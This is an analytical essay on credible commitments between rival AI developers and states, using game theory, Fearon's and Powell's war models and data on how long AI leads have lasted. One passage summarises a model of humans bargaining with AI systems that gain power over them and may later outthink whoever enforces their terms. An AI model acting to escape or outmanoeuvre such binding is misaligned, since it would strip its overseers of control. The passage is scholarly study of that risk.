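# Cooperation and commitment after conflict between AI developers and rival states or labs

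## What is promised after a contest over AI, and why might the promise fail?

States and companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems may eventually prefer to stop competing and agree on terms. If one side is ahead by then, the terms are hard to rely on, because that side may later be able to ignore them. The same problem arises in arms control, peace treaties and long contracts, and most of the theory comes from the study of those subjects.

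Suppose one state is a year ahead of another in AI and pulling away. The trailing state agrees to stop training large models and opens its data centres to inspectors. In return, the leader promises never to use its systems against the other's government or territory, to sell it access to them, and to pay it a share of the profits. Both do better on these terms than by continuing to race. But the trailing state delivers its side within months, while the leader must keep its promises for decades. By the time the later payments are due, the trailing state has no competing model, few engineers who could build one, and perhaps no weapon that still deters, so it can do little but protest if the leader stops paying.

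For states and companies alike, the stronger party is the side that a contest leaves better able to harm the other or to do without it, and the other side is the weaker party. The stronger party can easily make a promise, but the promise becomes a commitment only when something makes breaking it damaging to the promiser or impossible. A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to believe that the promiser will keep it when the time comes. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the terms more loosely. They count any pledge about future action as a commitment, and consider it credible if adversaries believe it. They also give the game theorists' stricter test, under which keeping the pledge must be the rational choice when it falls due. The stricter test is more useful for judging whether agreements will last, since a rival can believe a promise that won't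 be kept.

A commitment problem exists when both sides would gain from an agreement but one of them will later have the power and the incentive to break it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem among AI agents, where difficulty in making credible commitments can prevent gains that both sides want. It lists threats and extortion under the same heading. A party that can bind itself to keep a promise can often also bind itself to carry out a threat.

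### Who can still do what to whom

No court can compel either of two states to keep a promise, so enforcement falls to them and to any allies who care. The weaker state can cut off trade, sabotage data centres or, if it has nuclear weapons, retaliate with them. It can also launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects to be weaker later. Patell and Guest treat this danger as the main reason for the United States to offer reassurance, because a war with a near-peer would do it great harm even if it won. The writers they survey differ widely on how likely such a war is.

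How much of this leverage survives depends on whether AI can give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the holder can impose its will on rivals and keep the lead indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it unclear that this is possible, because the leader would have to push the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires several demanding technical conditions at once. A weaker state with a surviving nuclear force could therefore still punish an attack on its existence, but it could hardly use that force to collect unpaid licence fees. Promises of safety and promises of money need different kinds of backing, so a state may be able to enforce one but not the other. Patell and Guest use the term "restraint" only for promises of safety, meaning that the stronger party chooses not to use its advantage to threaten a rival's survival.

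Power is divided differently between a state and a developer under its jurisdiction. The state writes the law, buys the product and commands the police. The developer holds the models and employs the people who understand them, and it can refuse a contract, go to court or move some of its work abroad. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is an example. A court can hold a government to a contract, though the government may be able to change the law under which the court decides. The advantage would shift to the developer if the state could no longer replace its systems.

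Foreign governments may not accept that an AI company and its government are separate parties. Patell and Guest give the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which Chinese military researchers linked to the power of the American state. They add that the US government has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. A pledge from one of these companies to a foreign state is therefore worth little unless the US government backs it, and the company cannot promise that backing.

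Two developers have the fewest ways to hurt each other and the best access to courts. Either can cut off the other's access to its models, hire away its staff, undercut its prices or sue. In principle, a revenue-sharing contract is far easier to enforce between developers than between states. But if a company disbands its research team in exchange for access to a rival's model and the rival breaks the agreement, the company may win damages years later, which will not restore its competitive position. Competition law may also prevent two rivals from agreeing to stop competing, whatever their reasons.

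### Before, at and after the end of the contest

When a promise is made matters almost as much as what it says. While the outcome is still open, each side may turn out to be the loser, so each has a selfish reason to accept terms that protect losers. A rival may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Patell and Guest argue that such doubts reduce the reassurance needed, since it only has to keep the rival below the point at which it would choose war. The drawback of an early promise is the long wait before anyone has to honour it, during which governments fall and boards replace chief executives.

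At the end of the contest, the weaker party bargains with its remaining ability to carry on or to spoil the result, as in the example above. Much then depends on who has to fulfil their side of the deal first. A rival that dismantles all its data centres at once loses its leverage before the first payment arrives. If it closes them one at a time, in return for a payment each time, it can stop when the payments stop, at least until it reaches the last one.

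Once the contest is over, the weaker party has little to offer in return for a promise, and nobody can demand that the winner keep one. A promise from the winner is therefore closer to a policy than to a bargain. The winner may still have reasons to make one, such as calming third countries or its own citizens. A pledge of moderation made after winning also reveals more about what a party wants than one made while it is weak, when it may be moderate only because it lacks the power to act otherwise.

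### One round and many

Game theorists usually study this kind of trust with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, cooperating means keeping the agreement, and defecting means breaking it, for instance by training models in secret, withholding access or attacking. The table gives the payoffs, with A's first in each cell.

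| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A side that defects while its partner cooperates gets 5, and the partner gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If A expects B to cooperate, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If A expects B to defect, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A should therefore defect in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other would give each side an average of 2.5 a round, which is still less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

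Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't change the result, because the payoffs in the table stay the same. A commitment works by changing those payoffs. If a side that broke the agreement also lost 3 points, for example by forfeiting a deposit held by a neutral bank, it would get 2 points instead of 5 for exploiting a partner that cooperated, and cooperating would be the better choice.

Repeated dealings can partly replace a deposit. If the two sides expect to meet again, one that defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Suppose B cooperates until A defects, then never cooperates again. If A always cooperates, it earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3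 + 3δ + 3δ² + … in total. If A defects at once, it earns 5 and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ + δ² + …. When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. When δ is 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25, so A does better to defect.

This calculation rests on two assumptions that may not hold in a contest over AI. The first is that B can always answer a breach by reducing A's payoff from 3 to 1, but a party that has given up its models and data centres may be unable to do so. The second is that there will be another round. Payments and access are due every month, so the injured side soon sees a breach and can respond in kind. If one side's attack destroys the other's government, there is no later round in which that government can respond.

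### How long AI leads have lasted

If leads in AI are brief, today's weaker party will soon be able to respond to a broken promise, and the situation looks more like the repeated game. Patell and Guest make the related point that a rival state that expects the American advantage to be temporary needs the promise to hold only until the situation changes.

The best public record comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models had led it by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks, and none stayed on top for as long as 100 days.

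These figures are for individual models, and a company keeps its lead when its newer model overtakes its older one. Epoch AI also publishes the maker and release date of each record-setting model, so one can work out how long each company stayed in front.

| Company in front | From | Days (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | 72 |
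| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | March 31, 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | November 18, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | open |

OpenAI led for about 86 per cent of the days between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, although the lead changed hands nine times. Until June 2026, it regained every lead it lost within twelve weeks. The margins are also thin. Epoch's list of record-setters puts Fable 5 less than a point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, well within the error range, while its page on GPT-4's long lead puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, so the ninth change may not have happened.

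The lead has not changed hands between countries. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. Later estimates are similar, at about six and a half months in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* and six to seven in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Single releases can come closer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, had an index score between those of the American models that set records in February and March. But Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, that the gap may widen to as much as nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) take effect.

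Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how soon a capability reaches those without a leading laboratory. According to Epoch AI, they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, or by six if the open model must exceed the older closed model's score. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading companies do not always release their best systems. An October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, which is probably the more relevant figure for a party worried about attack.

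A future lead may last longer than earlier ones did. Followers have stayed close partly by drawing on the leader's work. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not use American models, methods and ideas soon after they appear. A leader that kept its best models to itself would remove some of that help. 80,000 Hours also puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and Patell and Guest raise the possibility that a small advantage in AI compounds into a much larger one. Finally, the whole record comes from years in which everybody kept racing, and a rival that gives up the contest in exchange for a promise also gives up the effort that kept earlier leads short.

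## Why would a stronger party break a promise that both sides wanted?

Two states that go to war over a territory lose lives and money and damage the territory, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war produces. The central puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is why two rational governments would fail to reach such an agreement if one always exists.

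Suppose a prize is worth 1, the stronger side would win a war for it with probability 0.7, and the war would destroy a tenth of its value. Fighting is then worth 0.63 to the stronger side and 0.27 to the weaker. These add up to only 0.9, so any split that gives the stronger side between 0.63 and 0.73 leaves both at least as well off as war would. Fearon objects that earlier explanations of war don't show why states fail to agree on such a split. Those explanations correctly point out that no world government punishes aggression and that declining states fear rising ones. But a rising state has strong reason to avoid a war while it is still weak, so it should offer concessions, now and later, that make attacking it not worthwhile.

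Fearon finds two convincing answers, the commitment problem and private information. Private information means that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and gains by misrepresenting them. He finds a third possibility, a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne, less compelling because states can usually add side payments. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the indivisible prize is a commitment problem too. Two claimants could draw lots, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the damage of fighting. They don't, because the loser of the draw might fight anyway. Powell compares this to arbitration between companies, which is better than a lawsuit only if the loser has to accept the ruling.

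### Why better information is not enough

Private information causes war when one side underrates the other and offers too little. This could easily happen in AI, because satellite images show the size of a data centre but not what a company trains inside it or how well the result works. Inspections and shared test results would help, because two sides that agreed about their relative strength could find a split that suited both.

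The commitment problem remains even when both sides know everything. If both can see that one side will later gain by breaking its promise, the side that depends on the promise may prefer to fight now. Powell gives two reasons to think that ignorance cannot explain every war. The first is that many wars last too long. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, although fighters usually have an accurate picture of their enemy after a few years. The second is the approach of the Second World War. British leaders made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted, and became readier to fight as they grew more certain. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell accepts that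 uncertainty mattered a great deal in the 1930s, but argues that removing it would not have produced a settlement.

Inspection can therefore stabilize or destabilize an AI agreement. Inspectors can reassure the trailing state if they find that the leader is weaker than feared, but they give it a reason to act quickly if they find that the leader will soon be able to ignore its promises.

### A two-period example

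Two sides have a pie worth 1 to divide in each of two periods. Either side can go to war instead of dividing. A war in the first period decides who gets both pies and destroys a tenth of their value. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.1 in the second, when the rising side will be the stronger party.

Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.26 to the declining side. To prevent a war, the most the rising side can offer now is the whole of the first pie, which is worth 1. In period two, the declining side could win only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 by fighting, so the rising side has no reason to offer it more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.09 to the declining side, which is less than 1.26, so it fights.

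Both sides can see that war is a bad outcome. It leaves the rising side with an expected 0.54. If the rising side could guarantee the declining side 0.26 of the second pie, the declining side would do as well as by fighting, and the rising side would keep 0.74. Any guarantee between 0.26 and 0.46 makes both better off than war, and the rising side would gladly sign one in period one. But in period two it can get away with giving only 0.09, so keeping a promise of 0.26 would mean giving up another 0.17. The declining side therefore needs more than a promise to be sure of getting that 0.17.

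Not every decline leads to this. If the declining side's later chance of winning were 0.4, it could still secure 0.36 in period two by threatening to fight. Peace would be worth 1.36 to that side, more than the 1.26 from war, and would hold without any promise.

### Powell's condition

Powell's general version has a pie to divide in every period, without end. At any time, either side can use force to lock in an expected share of everything still to come, at the cost of destroying some of it. Write *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) for what the rising side can lock in at time *t*, *M*<sub>D</sub>(*t*) for what the declining side can lock in, *B* for the value of all the pies from then on, and δ for the discount factor. The rising side can offer the whole of today's pie. From tomorrow on, it can credibly offer only what is left after subtracting what it could take by force, since it would never accept less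 than that. Bargaining fails if

δ*M*<sub>R</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>D</sub>(*t*)]

Bargaining fails when the rising side's power grows in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, with no discounting, the rising side can lock in 0.54 in period one and 0.81 in period two, an increase of 0.27. The surplus is 2 − 1.8 = 0.20, so bargaining fails.

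The shortfall here is 0.07 rather than the 0.17 found above because Powell uses the most that the rising side could credibly leave to the other, which is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The figure of 0.09 assumes that the rising side makes the final take-it-or-leave-it offer and gives away no more than it has to. If the declining side's later chance of winning is between about 0.18 and 0.29, peace depends on who makes the last offer.

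The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. If there is a third pie, and a war in any period settles that period and all later ones, fighting at once is worth 1.89 to the declining side. If its chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.1 by period two and stays there, it can secure only 0.18 from the last two pies, so peace is worth 1.18 even if it gets the whole first pie. If its chance drops to 0.5 in period two and reaches 0.1 only in period three, it can secure 0.90 from the last two pies, and peace is worth 1.90, just enough to make it better than fighting. The declining side loses the same amount of power in both cases, but the slower decline lets it demand a larger share for longer.

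But the more a war would destroy, the less reason the declining side has to start one. Powell also restates Fearon's model of preventive war, in which power shifts once and then stays fixed. When the future counts for almost as much as the present, the declining side fights if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the value that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a quarter, the shift must exceed 33 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough. The threshold increases with *d* because the rising side would also lose from a later war, which limits what it can extort.

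In these examples the shift in power comes from outside the bargain, but the bargain itself can also cause one. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights during the Six-Day War of 1967, where giving up land would have made the next demand harder to resist, and he shows that bargaining breaks down there for the same reason. An AI agreement in which the trailing state stops training large models is a similar concession. It might cut that state's later chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.1, so a peace that would have held without a guarantee now needs one.

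### What AI adds to the problem

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that powerful AI makes worse. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty agreed today has to deter a future United States that may be far richer and have much less to fear from other countries. If AI brings enormous growth, a sum that looks huge now may later be too small to matter.

In the two-period example, the gain from breaking the promise grows quickly as the second pie gets larger. Suppose the second pie is worth 10 instead of 1. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 11 × 0.9 = 6.93 to the declining side, so even after receiving the whole first pie it needs 5.93 later. The rising side could get away with giving it only 0.90. Breaking the promise would gain the rising side 5.03, about five times the whole first pie. It cannot put up a deposit of that size in period one because it doesn't yet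 have the money.

For a similar reason, good behaviour today is weak evidence of how a government will act once its rivals can no longer hurt it.

The second difficulty is the type shift problem. In game theory, a party's type is its hidden disposition, which here means whether it is restrained or would exploit a dominant position. In standard models, a party's type never changes, but Patell and Guest point out that governments change hands and leaders change their minds. Power may also change the people who hold it. No official has ever held as much power as a decisive strategic advantage would give, so a rival may assume the worst about its effects.

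They calculate how much of this risk a rival can accept. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it is dominant, *c* the rival's loss from a preventive war, and *V*<sub>B</sub> the rival's loss if the dominant state destroys its sovereignty. The expected loss from waiting is *pV*<sub>B</sub>, so the rival waits only if *p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. If losing its sovereignty would be ten times as bad as fighting now, it can accept a risk of at most 10 per cent. It is hard for a country that elects a president every four years to keep the risk that low, particularly if the promise has to last for decades.

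When a promise is about money, offering a larger sum can offset some of the doubt that it will be kept. In the original example, the declining side would accept a promise of 0.35 instead of 0.26 if it thought the rising side was about two-thirds likely to keep it. But a larger promise is also more tempting to break. A promise not to destroy a state cannot be made larger, so doubt about it is harder to offset.

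The type shift problem also limits what honesty can achieve. Today's US leaders could open every file they have and still be unable to show rivals what their successors will want. Good enough evidence would solve the problem if it were only one of private information, meaning that the United States was restrained and rivals failed to see it.

### Could one side really become that strong?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race towards superintelligence, a system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if the first state to build one gains a decisive military advantage, its rivals should see the project as a threat to their existence. The rivals would also have to attack before the system was finished, because a decisive advantage would leave them unable to deter its owner afterwards.

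A full nuclear attack would be suicidal, but Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope that the United States would not escalate. On their account, a state can race without a serious risk of war only if it can keep the project secret, or if its rivals don't understand what is at stake or believe they can win the race themselves.

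A decisive advantage would also weaken the usual ways of enforcing promises. A state that breaks a treaty normally risks losing trade and allies, but a state that dominated all the others might not care. In the two-period example, if the rising side is certain to win in period two and would lose nothing by fighting then, the declining side can secure none of the second pie, and the promise that needs backing grows from 0.17 to the full 0.26. The destructiveness of war also stops protecting the declining side, since that protection depends on the rising side also having something to lose later.

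Katzke and Futerman say superintelligence would give such an advantage only if it defeated nuclear deterrence and produced a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual improvement. They don't argue that it would give this advantage. Their requirements are close to Powell's, because a sudden leap would make the shift in power fast and the loss of nuclear deterrence would make it large.

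America's short lead over China so far does not look like a sudden leap, and the nuclear requirement looks even harder to meet. Patell and Guest cite forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that the technical conditions make a decisive advantage unlikely even for the only country with powerful AI. If that is right, the commitment problem between nuclear states is mainly about lesser harms, such as withheld payments or lost access.

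However, the danger of preventive attack depends on what rivals believe, and they may fear an advantage that turns out to be impossible. Among the writers Patell and Guest survey, Hendrycks and his co-authors consider preventive conflict most likely, and Burdette and his co-authors consider it least likely. One reason for siding with the lower estimates is that a rival needs less reassurance if it doubts that power will shift at all. The declining side can secure only 0.09 in period two if power shifts, but if it doesn't, that side keeps its 0.7 chance of winning and can secure 0.63.

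| Declining side's estimate that power will shift | Expected share of the second pie without a promise | Extra amount the rising side must guarantee if power shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.31 | none |

If the declining side puts the chance of a shift in power below about 68 per cent, it keeps the peace without any promise. A rival that is only fairly confident of its own decline may therefore need little or nothing from the leader. But this peace can fail if the rival becomes more certain. One impressive demonstration might raise its estimate from 60 per cent to 95 per cent, which would give it a reason to attack if it still could.

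If the stronger party's advantage is temporary, its promise needs to last only until the rival catches up, as Patell and Guest point out. But in Powell's model, a party that is about to lose its advantage has a motive to fight. Suppose, in the three-pie example, that the weaker side's chance of winning is 0.7 in period one, 0.1 in period two and 0.7 in period three. In period two, the temporary leader can expect 1.62 pies from a war over the last two. Peace can give it at most 1.37, because the other side will be able to demand 0.63 of the final pie. The leader would therefore attack in period two, and the other side, foreseeing this, would attack in period one. If war would destroy more than a fifth of the value, the leader would prefer peace. A short lead is therefore much safer between states with survivable nuclear forces than between states that could win a war with little destruction.

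### Promising before power has shifted

The declining side has a much better bargaining position in period one than it will have later. It can threaten a war worth 1.26 to it and use that threat to demand a guarantee of at least 0.26. By period two, the same threat is worth 0.09.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about humans and AI systems rather than rival developers. In its two-period model, humans can decide after the first period to halt the transition to more capable AI that no longer depends on them. If they let it continue, they bargain again from a weaker position. Humans halt whenever they expect the second agreement to leave them worse off than the first, even if some other division of the gains would have made both parties better off. If the AI could commit in advance to a particular share, humans would halt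 only when no division would make both parties better off.

Mohseni infers that a device for binding the AI is most likely to work if humans set it up while they still have leverage, meaning that the AI still needs what they supply or that they can still seriously harm its interests. The two sides bargain over the device's terms, so those terms reflect who is stronger at the time. The device must also bind an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces the terms. Mohseni assumes without proof that human leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable.

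The advice applies only partly to rival states, since a state can recover lost ground in ways that Mohseni's humans cannot. But a trailing state that is unsure whether the leader's advantage is real faces the same timing problem. If it waits for proof before asking for guarantees, it may have much less to bargain with by then.

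## When does the stronger party gain by keeping its word?

Breaking an agreement brings an immediate gain but later losses, so a self-interested party keeps its word when the losses outweigh the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, *T* (temptation) is the 5 for exploiting a cooperating partner, *R* (reward) is the 3 for mutual cooperation, and *P* (punishment) is the 1 for mutual defection. The strategy used there, never cooperating again once the other side has defected, is called the grim trigger.

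If both sides use it, the totals worked out earlier become *R*/(1 − δ) for always cooperating and *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ) for defecting at once. Cooperating is worth at least as much when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

In the basic table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The threat to defect forever is believable, because a side that expects the other to do so can do no better than defect too. It is also harsh, because one mistaken accusation ends cooperation permanently. More forgiving strategies are meant to avoid that.

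The formula applies when the injured side notices a breach after one round. If noticing takes two rounds, the cheater collects the payoff of 5 twice, and δ², rather than δ, must reach 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.71. Inspectors who shorten the delay make an agreement easier to keep even if they can't punish anyone.

The folk theorem generalises the result. Suppose that a game has no known last round and that the players care enough about the future. Then any division of the gains that gives each side more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by departing from it on its own. A lasting agreement is therefore possible, but the theorem doesn't show that one is likely. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, and so are many lopsided agreements. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal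 Bó and Fréchette, 2016) quotes the economist Jean Tirole's description of this abundance as "an embarrassment of riches".

### Terms between unequal parties

When one side is stronger, it gets 6 by defecting on a partner that cooperates and 2 when both defect. The weaker party gets 4 and 1 in the same situations. If both cooperate, they divide a total of 6 in each round. Each side has its own threshold for δ, and the agreement lasts only if δ reaches the higher one.

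With an equal split of 3 each, the weaker party needs a δ of 0.33 to keep its word, while the stronger needs (6 − 3)/(6 − 2), or 0.75. If the stronger party gets 4 and the weaker gets 2, the stronger needs 0.5 and the weaker needs 0.67, so the weaker party is more likely to cheat. The most durable split, about 3.71 to 2.29, makes the two thresholds equal at 0.57. The original formula gives the same answer when applied to the two parties' combined payoffs. The temptation payoffs add up to 10, cooperation yields 6 and mutual defection yields 3, and (10 − 6)/(10 − 3) is 0.57.

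A weaker party may therefore do better by asking for less. If δ is 0.65, an equal split will collapse and leave the weaker party with 1 per round, while a split that gives it 2.29 per round can last.

The stronger party's payoff from mutual defection is what it still gets after the weaker party has retaliated as hard as it can. That payoff rises when the stronger party finds another supplier for its chips or another market for its products, or when the weaker party gives up its means of retaliating. The table shows how the most durable terms change as this payoff rises and all other payoffs stay fixed.

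| Stronger party's payoff from mutual defection | Most durable split (stronger to weaker) | δ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 to 2.29 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 4 to 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4.4 to 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 5 to 1 | no δ below 1 is enough |

As the stronger party becomes more dominant, the best available terms require the weaker party to concede more in return for a less reliable promise. Once the stronger party can get 5 without an agreement, the two sides together get 6 whether or not they cooperate, so cooperation produces no extra gain to reward either side for continuing it.

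Agreements with fixed terms fail earlier than those whose terms can change. If the stronger party would get 2 from mutual defection, a 4 to 2 split requires a discount factor δ of 0.67. If its payoff from mutual defection rises to 4, the stronger party does as well without the agreement as with it, and will take the 6 it can get by defecting, however patient it is. The two sides could still preserve the agreement by changing the split to 4.4 and 1.6, if δ is at least 0.8 and the weaker party agrees in time.

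Growth that the stronger party can have without the agreement makes the agreement harder to keep. If AI makes the leader rich mainly through trade with its rivals, the leader has more to lose from a breach each year, but if its own data centres and factories do all the work, it has less to lose each year. Growth in all payoffs together does not cause this problem. The threshold is a ratio, so multiplying every payoff by ten leaves it unchanged, and if all payoffs grow steadily, agreements become easier to keep because the later rounds are worth more. Growth of 10 per cent a round has the same effect as raising δ from 0.8 to 0.88.

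### When the contest may end

A discount factor of 0.9 is well above most of these thresholds. But if each round brings a 30 per cent chance that the contest ends for good, perhaps because one side gains a decisive strategic advantage, there is only a 70 per cent chance of another round, and the effective δ falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. That is still enough to sustain the 3.71 to 2.29 split, but not a 4 to 2 split or equal shares. If the stronger party already gets 4 from mutual defection, the agreement can survive only if the chance of an ending stays below about 11 per cent a round.

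Cooperation is harder to sustain when both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a breach in that round, so both sides defect. Neither side then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If both sides reason this way, an agreement to cooperate until a fixed date should fail at once.

These calculations treat the ending as an accident that neither side can influence. In a race for AI, though, a side may be able to win by breaking the agreement. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, models this situation. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace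 and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either has accelerated, both also lose *c*, which represents the harm from disasters such as new weapons or loss of control.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with a lower probability, *x*. Accelerating alone is therefore worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when this exceeds the shared cost, *c*. If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, accelerating alone raises the chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. Both countries then race if *c* is 1. If *c* is 3, neither wants to race unless it expects the other to, so they face an assurance problem instead.

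Abraham and her co-authors then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Under a grim trigger, once one country accelerates, its rival accelerates in every later round. The country that breaks the pact therefore gets a head start of only one round, and it makes certain that both will suffer the shared loss when AGI arrives. The head start is worth 2 if AGI arrives in that round. If there are no profits along the way and the shared loss is still 1, a breach is justified only if the chance of arrival in that round is above 50 per cent. A pact that holds while AGI seems distant can therefore break as it comes near, although the paper keeps the chance of arrival constant and leaves a changing one to future work.

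In that example, if both countries believed that the winner would keep a promise to hand over more than 2 of its 10, the head start would be worth less than 1, and neither would gain by accelerating alone. But the winner would have to keep that promise after the game was over, when the loser had no moves left. Abraham and her co-authors also assume equal payoffs, so their results don't show how a stronger country would behave. They note that unequal payoffs could change the game.

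RAND's later paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), gives less reason to expect repeated play to produce cooperation. It models the United States and China through a series of games. In the simplest, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each country's best choice is to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition more intense. Only cumulative shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. In both papers, fear of a common disaster can restrain the two countries when mutual trust would not.

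### Punishments that both sides would cancel

A grim trigger, which punishes a breach by defecting forever, also hurts the side that uses it. Suppose an agreement gives the stronger party 4 a round and the weaker party 2, and the stronger party breaks it to take 6. If the weaker party then defects forever, they get 2 and 1 a round. Both would prefer to return to 4 and 2, and the stronger party can propose that immediately. If the weaker party is likely to accept, the stronger party loses nothing by the breach and can do the same again later.

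In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), the economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin looked for agreements in which the two sides would never both prefer to drop the prescribed punishment and return to another part of the plan. Such an agreement has to make punishment worthwhile for the side that carries it out.

One solution is a penance. In the basic table, a side that has defected must cooperate for one round while the other side defects, and then normal cooperation resumes. The injured side gets 5 in that round instead of 3, so it has no reason to waive the penance. The offender gains 2 by defecting and loses 3 a round later, so it is better off not defecting if δ is at least 0.67. The grim trigger requires only 0.5, but the injured side can be relied on to insist on the penance.

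The penance might be a large payment to the injured state or a period in which that state gets the offender's technology free. The offender has to accept it, though, and a dominant party has little reason to. Suppose the penance leaves the stronger party with 0 for one round, after which the most durable split resumes. The stronger party accepts if δ is at least 0.54 when a permanent breakdown would give it 2 a round, but δ must be at least 0.91 when a breakdown would give it 4.

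An agreement between parties whose relative power is changing needs new terms from time to time, so refusing ever to renegotiate isn't a good answer either. The weaker party would have to distinguish revisions that preserve the agreement from demands that would reward a breach if granted. This is easier if the original agreement specifies when and how the shares may change.

### How people play repeated games

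Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey (*Journal of Economic Literature*, 2018) tests the basic theory on data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. The subjects played prisoner's dilemmas in fixed pairs. After each round, a random draw with odds known to everyone decided whether the pair would play another, which let the experimenters set δ. Each subject played at least seven such games, whether the treatment was repeated or one-shot.

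The table gives the survey's estimates of how often people cooperate in the first round of a game with one set of payoffs. With these payoffs, the grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.33.

| Chance of another round | Subjects' first game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

With experience, people cooperated less where, in theory, cooperation cannot last, and more where the future was very likely to matter. Dal Bó and Fréchette found the same decline in an earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, when cooperation was not an equilibrium. But in the middle row, only half the subjects cooperate even in their fifteenth game, although δ is well above the threshold. Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible, but Dal Bó and Fréchette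 conclude that most people cooperate only when doing so is also a safe choice despite doubts about the other player.

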